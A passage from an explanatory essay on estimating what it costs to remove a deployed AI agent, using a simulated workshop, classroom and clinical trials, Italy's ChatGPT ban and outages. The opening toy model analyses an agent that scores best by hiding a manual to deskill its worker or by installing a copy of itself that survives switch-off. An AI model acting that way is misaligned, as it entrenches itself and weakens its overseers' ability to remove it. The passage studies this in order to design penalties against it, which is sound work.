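A designer could test removal cost itself in a simulated workshop with one worker and one agent. In the first round, the agent must teach the worker the agent's job, hide the manual so that the worker forgets the job, or install a copy of itself. The workshop then runs for ten rounds. If the agent keeps running, the workshop produces 100 units in total, whichever action the agent chose. If the workshop had never had an agent, the worker would produce 60. After the agent is removed, a worker who was taught the job produces 90 units, and one who has forgotten it produces 30. If the agent installed a copy, the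 workshop produces 100 units when the copy stays on and 30 when it stops with the agent.

The agent earns 100 for the work, less 2 if it teaches or 1 if it installs a copy. It therefore prefers to hide the manual unless the penalty gives it a reason not to. With λ at 0.5, the scores are:

| Penalty | Teaches | Hides the manual | Installs a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 100 | 99 |
| Never deployed | 78 | 80 | 79 |
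| Switched off now, copy keeps running | 93 | 65 | 99 |
| Switched off now, copy stops too | 93 | 65 | 64 |
| Stepwise, signed | 113 | 85 | 84 |
| Stepwise, one-sided | 98 | 85 | 84 |
| Stepwise, absolute | 83 | 85 | 84 |

The stepwise rows compare each choice with leaving the worker as capable as before, and assume that the copy stops too. An agent that maximises its score hides the manual under the never-deployed baseline and under absolute charges. It installs a copy if the designer forgets to count the copy as part of the agent. In the other three cases it teaches the worker.

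We can add a phase-out by letting the worker relearn the job before the ten rounds begin. If relearning brings an untaught worker back to 60 units, and the copy stops too, the agent scores 93 for teaching and 80 for hiding the manual. It still teaches, but teaching now beats hiding the manual by 13 points instead of 28.

Two variants catch problems that the basic test misses. In the first, the worker has already forgotten the job when the test begins. Under one-sided charges, the agent scores 98 for teaching and 100 for leaving the manual hidden, so it doesn't repair the damage. Under signed charges, it scores 128 for teaching. In the second variant, there is no manual to hide, and the worker forgets a little each round because the agent does all the work. The stepwise charge can then stay at zero, as it did when the hospital's schedulers slowly lost their skills.

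The same test could work with a language model in a simulated office. One job in Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' benchmark is already close to this setup. The agent resolves support tickets and can either use an approved handoff queue or leave hidden notes for its own later sessions. To measure removal cost, the designer would stop the agent halfway through and give the remaining tickets to people who have only what it left behind. A second group would take over from an agent that had never been allowed to hide notes, and a third would do the whole job without any agent. By counting the tickets each group resolves, the designer could measure outcomes in each scenario that an auditor at a real hospital has to estimate.

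## Estimating removal cost from trials, bans and outages

A designer can run a simulated workshop with and without the agent, but an auditor cannot rerun events in a real hospital. The auditor has to use other people, or the same people at another time, to estimate what would happen without the agent, and that choice determines the baseline. People who never had the AI show roughly what would have happened if nobody had deployed it, while people who have just lost it show what happens after a switch-off. A randomised trial that gives an AI to some people and later takes it away includes both groups.

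### Trials that take the AI away

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) reports such a trial with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In each session, a teacher reviewed a maths topic, and the students practised and then sat an exam without books or AI. During practice, the control classes had only their textbooks and notes. Other classes could also use either GPT Base, a chat program much like ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which had the solutions and was instructed to give hints instead of answers. Both ran on GPT-4.

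Students practising with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the control group, and those with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, the GPT Base students scored 17% lower than the control group, while the GPT Tutor students scored about the same. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the scores behind these percentages on a scale from 0 to 1. The control group averaged 0.284 in practice and 0.321 in the exam. The GPT Base students scored 0.137 higher in practice and 0.054 lower in the exam.

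The gain in practice is the removal cost against the never-deployed baseline, because it compares students who have the AI with students who never had it. The shortfall in the exam is dependence loss. Adding the two gives the removal cost against switching off now. In this table, the control group's score is 100 in both practice and exam:

| Version | With the AI | Never had it | After losing it | Cost against never deployed | Cost against switching off now |
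|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 148 | 100 | 83 | 48 | 65 |
| GPT Tutor | 227 | 100 | 99 | 127 | 128 |

GPT Tutor has by far the larger removal cost against either baseline, but almost no dependence loss. An auditor who looked only at removal cost would blame the wrong program.

The last column is approximate because the practice and exam questions were different and the students had their books for only one of the two sets. A cleaner trial would let a random half of the AI users keep the AI during the exam. Students with the AI, students who had just lost it and students who had never had it would then all answer the same questions.

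The 17% is also uncertain. The researchers assigned about fifty whole classes, and their reported standard error implies a range from about 3% to 30%.

The students at this school were still learning, but those who relied on GPT Base learned less from their practice than the control group did. Their dependence loss was this shortfall, not forgetting. Comparing each student with their own earlier score could miss it, because a student can improve and still end up behind where they would have been without GPT Base.

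*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports trials with 1,222 American adults recruited online. Some solved problems with a sidebar containing GPT-5, which had been given the correct answers. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. In the first experiment, on fractions, people who had lost the AI solved 57% of those three problems, compared with 74% for people who had never had it.

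A flaw in the design may explain much of that gap. The researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people with the AI could pass by copying. In the AI group, 185 of the 191 people stayed in the study, compared with only 120 of the 163 in the control group, which probably lost its weakest members. In the second experiment, the researchers screened people with a short test before anyone had the AI, and gave the control group a sidebar that also disappeared. The gap shrank to 6 percentage points, 71% against 77%, with a margin of error of about 5 or 6 points. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, found 76% against 89%.

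An auditor could easily repeat the first mistake, for example by studying only the schedulers who perform well while Agent A is running.

In the second experiment, 61% of participants who had the AI said they had mainly asked it for answers. They solved 65% of the last problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. Participants chose how to use the AI, so this comparison isn't randomised, but it is consistent with the difference between GPT Base and GPT Tutor.

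Part of the loss may come from people trying less hard rather than being less able. In the reading experiment, people who had lost the AI skipped 8% of the problems, compared with 1% in the control group. Their pay didn't depend on getting answers right, so a scheduler with patients waiting would have more reason to keep trying. The researchers tested everyone immediately, so nobody knows whether the gap would have lasted until the next day. These experiments measure dependence loss in the first few minutes after a switch-off, following about 15 minutes of use, whereas the hospital's schedulers have used Agent A for a year.

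### Doctors who lose their AI for a day

Colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel, is the clearest real case where the baseline determines whether removing an AI looks like a loss or a gain. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. They measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

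In the three months before the AI arrived, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards they found them in 25.3% of examinations with the AI and 22.4% of those without it. If the earlier rate stands in for a world where the clinics never adopted the AI, the removal costs are:

against never deployed: 25.3 − 28.4 = −3.1 percentage points

against switching off now: 25.3 − 22.4 = 2.9 percentage points

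For every 1,000 patients, doctors would find adenomas in about 29 fewer people than they do now if the AI were switched off. But if the clinics had never adopted it, doctors would have found them in about 31 more people than they do now. If both figures are right, the clinics have reason to keep the AI even though adopting it reduced detection.

The second figure comes from a better comparison than the first. The clinics were in a trial that switched the AI on or off automatically by date, so doctors couldn't save it for difficult patients. No such rule determined which patients were examined before the AI arrived and which were examined afterwards. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. Of the examinations in the study, they did 795 before the AI arrived and 1,382 afterwards.

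The patients had also changed. Those examined without AI in the later period were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and adenomas are much more common after 60. More of them were men, who have adenomas more often. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma without AI had fallen by 31%, but they could adjust only for what the clinics had recorded. The two clinics with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, which might partly mean that their rates had been unusually high in the autumn and returned to normal in the winter. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone had made the doctors worse.

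To estimate properly what would have happened if the AI had never been deployed, the researchers would have needed similar clinics, preferably chosen at random, that went without it through the same winter.

A rough calculation from the published counts, treating every examination as independent, puts the removal cost between −7.5 and 1.4 points when measured against never having deployed the AI, and between −1.5 and 7.5 points when measured against switching it off now. Both ranges include zero, so either figure could be due to chance. The true ranges are probably wider, because only 19 doctors did the examinations. The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% in examinations without the AI is better established, with a published range of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the study gives stronger evidence of dependence loss than of either removal cost. Researchers would need about 3,200 examinations in each group,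 more than four times as many as these clinics had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference.

The clinics also never removed the AI permanently. A doctor who worked without it one day might have it back the next, and so never had a long period to practice working without it. The 22.4% figure is therefore closer to the effect of a one-day outage than to the effect in the months after a permanent removal. If skill recovers with practice, as the models of delegation predict, the lasting loss would be smaller.

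Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 points, and suggest that part of this gain may arise because doctors who had grown used to AI did worse without it. A trial at the Polish clinics after the AI arrived would have shown a gain of 2.9 points, even though doctors had found more adenomas before it was installed than they later did with it. If the same doctors perform examinations with and without AI, randomly assigning patients between the two estimates how much detection would fall if the AI were switched off now. To estimate the never-deployed baseline, researchers have to randomly assign doctors or whole clinics, and keep some of them from using the AI throughout.

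### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and people in Italy lost access for four weeks. Economists call this a natural experiment, because a decision outside the users' control separated people who lost the product from similar people who kept it. Comparing Italian programmers with programmers in nearby countries gives an estimate of the difference between switching the AI off and keeping it running. The comparison has no never-deployed baseline, because programmers in all these countries had been able to use ChatGPT since its release four months earlier.

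While the ban was still in force, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, reported that the output of Italian developers fell by about 50% in the first two working days and then recovered. They used records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The 50% is a drop of 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 2.4%, in the chance that a developer published a software release on a given day. It applies only to developers who listed a company or other organisation on their profile. Wider measures of the same developers' activity showed no clear change.

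Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper a year later with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). They followed more than 36,000 users for four working days before the ban and four after it, and found no clear effect on overall output. Less experienced developers (those with newer accounts) were about 10% more likely to be active in the first two days without ChatGPT. This may be because ChatGPT often gave wrong code at the time and beginners lost time on mistakes they couldn't spot. However, the chance that a developer closed an issue (a reported bug or request) fell by nearly a third.

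Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, compared Italian developers with similar ones in France and Portugal, from eight weeks before Italy's ChatGPT ban to four weeks after it. They counted new projects, changes to code and proposed changes. Output fell by 6.4% during the ban and returned to its earlier level once the ban ended. Among the quarter of developers with the newest accounts, output fell by 15.2% and hadn't fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT came back.

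| Study | Period after the ban began | Measure | Change in Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | 2 working days | Chance of a software release, developers with an affiliation | About −50% |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | 4 working days | Chance of any output, all developers | No clear change |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | First 2 working days | Chance of any output, newer accounts | About +10% |
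| Bonabi and colleagues | 4 weeks | Amount of output, all developers | −6.4% |
| Bonabi and colleagues | 4 weeks | Amount of output, newest quarter | −15.2% |

An auditor could use this one event to argue that losing ChatGPT was a disaster, made no difference or helped beginners. These conclusions differ partly because the measurement windows differ in length. A two-day window mostly captures people's surprise and their search for a way round the ban, while a four-week window is long enough to include work they would have started with ChatGPT's help.

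That doesn't account for all of the difference. Bonabi and colleagues estimate that output in the first week was 7.9% below its level just before the ban, and that week includes the four working days in which Kreitmeir and Raschky found no overall change. The difference may come from what each study measured. A developer who makes three changes to a program in a day instead of six has halved their output, but still counts as active if the researcher only records whether they did anything.

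The weekly estimates for the rest of the ban were falls of 2.9%, 0.7% and 7.4%. Each has a margin of error of 7 to 9 points, so we can't tell from them whether the developers adapted and then struggled again or whether the loss was steady. Someone who looked only at the third week would have concluded that the developers had recovered.

The researchers also disagree about whether any rival general-purpose chatbot was available in Italy during the study. Bonabi and colleagues state that none was, while Kreitmeir and Raschky state that Claude and Bard were. GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool, kept working. Google searches for VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped after the ban. The Italian figures therefore measure the loss of official access to ChatGPT while some people still used it and others used something else.

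That may be the right comparison for a regulator considering a similar ban, but it understates what programmers would lose if they couldn't use any AI. The figures also don't apply well to 2026, when programmers have more chatbots to switch to and delegate far more work to them.

Bonabi and colleagues summarise their main result as a 6.4% increase in productivity from access to ChatGPT, but they measured a 6.4% fall when access stopped. The two are equal only if developers could work alone as well after four months of use as they could before. If some had become less able, part of the 6.4% is dependence loss, and the benefit of having ChatGPT was smaller than the loss from removing it. Separating the benefit from the dependence loss would require a comparison group that never had ChatGPT.

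### Learning from outages

Few auditors will have a government ban to study, but most software has occasional outages. An unplanned outage removes the product briefly, before anyone can prepare, and the operator's logs usually record exactly when it began and ended.

A removal cost estimated from a short outage can be far too low. If Agent A has already posted the schedule for the next fortnight, the hospital loses almost nothing when the agent is out for a day, but it loses 465 units when the agent is out for a year. For an agent that reassigns theatres during emergencies, the loss might instead be greatest in the first hour.

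If the schedulers expect Agent A back by the afternoon, they may also put off the hard cases and catch up the next day. An auditor who stops counting when the agent returns will record this delay as lost work, so the count should run until the backlog is cleared. Staff who believe that an agent is gone for good start looking for a replacement instead of waiting.

Outages don't happen at random either. If Agent A tends to crash when the hospital is busiest, comparing outage days with ordinary days will mix the effect of losing the agent with the effect of a busy day. The auditor could compare the hospital with others that were equally busy but used a different server.

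Researchers can check an estimate by repeating the calculation for a date without a ban or outage. Kreitmeir and Raschky did this for the Italian ban, first as if it had begun a week earlier and then as if it had happened before Easter the previous year. They found no clear effect in either case, which makes it less likely that they had mistaken the effect of the run-up to Easter for that of losing ChatGPT.

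### Asking people what they would accept

Researchers can also ask people how much they would need to be paid to give up a product, instead of observing them without it. The answers depend on who else gives it up. In experiments by Bursztyn and colleagues, TikTok users on average wanted $55 to leave the platform while others stayed, but would have paid $24 for everyone to leave.

When one student quits TikTok alone, that is one person's switch-off. The product still exists, and the student misses what everyone else is talking about. If 1,000 such students each want $55 to quit alone, adding up their answers gives a cost of $55,000 for removing TikTok. If all 1,000 quit together, the estimated cost is −$24,000, which is a gain. The $55,000 would be correct only if each student could lose TikTok while the other 999 kept it, which can't happen to all of them at once.

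The published 2025 version reports the same reversal for Instagram. Bursztyn and colleagues call such products traps, because people keep using them while preferring that they didn't exist. An AI that polishes job applications could become a trap too. Each applicant would lose by giving it up alone, but if everyone gave it up, employers might choose much as they did before and applicants would save the subscription fee.

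Students who leave TikTok together for four weeks still have the habits and friendships they formed while using it, so leaving together only approximates the never-deployed baseline. Asking whether they would prefer a world without the platform comes closer, but their answers have no consequences because researchers can't carry out that choice, whereas they can actually pay people to leave.

The monthly sums that Brynjolfsson and colleagues collected for giving up all AI tools also apply to individuals who stop using AI now. The participants had already arranged their work around AI, so the sums probably include some dependence loss as well as benefit.

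People can price only the losses they know about. Bastani and colleagues found that students at the Turkish school who had practised with GPT Base did worse in the exam but didn't think they had done worse or learned less. Those who had practised with GPT Tutor wrongly believed it had improved their results. If the hospital's schedulers are equally unaware of how rusty they have become, a survey will miss much of the 105 units of dependence loss. Surveys are more useful for things that performance records leave out, such as how much people would miss an AI they are fond of.

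### Planning an estimate

An auditor should begin by writing down the baseline, including who loses the agent, how much notice they get and what they may use instead. That determines which study to look for or run:

| Baseline | Study that can estimate it | Who stands in for the world without the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Never deployed | Introduce the agent first at randomly chosen sites | Sites still waiting for it |
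| Switched off now | Withdraw it without notice at randomly chosen sites, or use a ban or an outage | Sites that have just lost it |
| Phased out | Give randomly chosen sites notice and help to prepare, then withdraw it | Sites going through the phase-out |

The never-deployed comparison has to start before the agent is deployed. A hospital group can switch off Agent A at some of its sites in any year, but once every site has it, there are none left that have never had it. The group could introduce the agent at half its sites, chosen by lot, a year before the rest. This would add little delay if the group can't install it everywhere at once anyway. Schedulers shouldn't move between the two halves, or the waiting sites will become like the Polish clinics, where the same doctors worked with and without the AI.

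If a trial isn't possible, the auditor can look for a ban or outage that matches the removal they have in mind. A four-week national ban is a poor guide to what happens when one hospital ends its contract, because that hospital can borrow staff from neighbours that still have the agent.

The auditor should choose the measurement window and the outcome measure before seeing any results. In Italy, someone free to choose them afterwards could have reported anything from a fall of half to a gain of a tenth. The window should be as long as the removal would last, or at least long enough for the monthly loss to level off, which takes six months for Agent A. Measuring at several points also shows how fast people recover, which a single total would not show.

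The error range depends on how many separate units the study has, which is usually fewer than it seems. If one agent plans the operations for all of a hospital's thousands of patients, those patients count as something closer to a single case.

Suppose a hospital group uses Agent A at 24 hospitals and switches it off for six months at 12 of them, chosen at random. The 12 that keep it average 780 units and the others 495, so the estimated removal cost is 285 units per hospital. If hospitals' six-month totals typically differ from the average for their set of 12 by about 120 units, the 95% range is roughly 285 ± 100. Halving that margin would take about four times as many hospitals. The range accounts only for chance, so the auditor should also show how much the estimate changes under other reasonable choices, such as a different measure or a different set of comparison hospitals.

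How precise the estimate has to be depends on the decision. The suspected fault would lose the hospital 3,000 units over a year, or 1,500 over six months. With a removal cost of 285 units, switching the agent off is worthwhile over six months if the chance of the fault is above 19% (285 divided by 1,500). Given the error range, that threshold could be anywhere from about 12% to 26%. The hospital can therefore switch the agent off without a better study if engineers put the chance at 40%. If they put it at 18%, the hospital needs a larger trial or a more thorough search for the fault, and the search is probably quicker.
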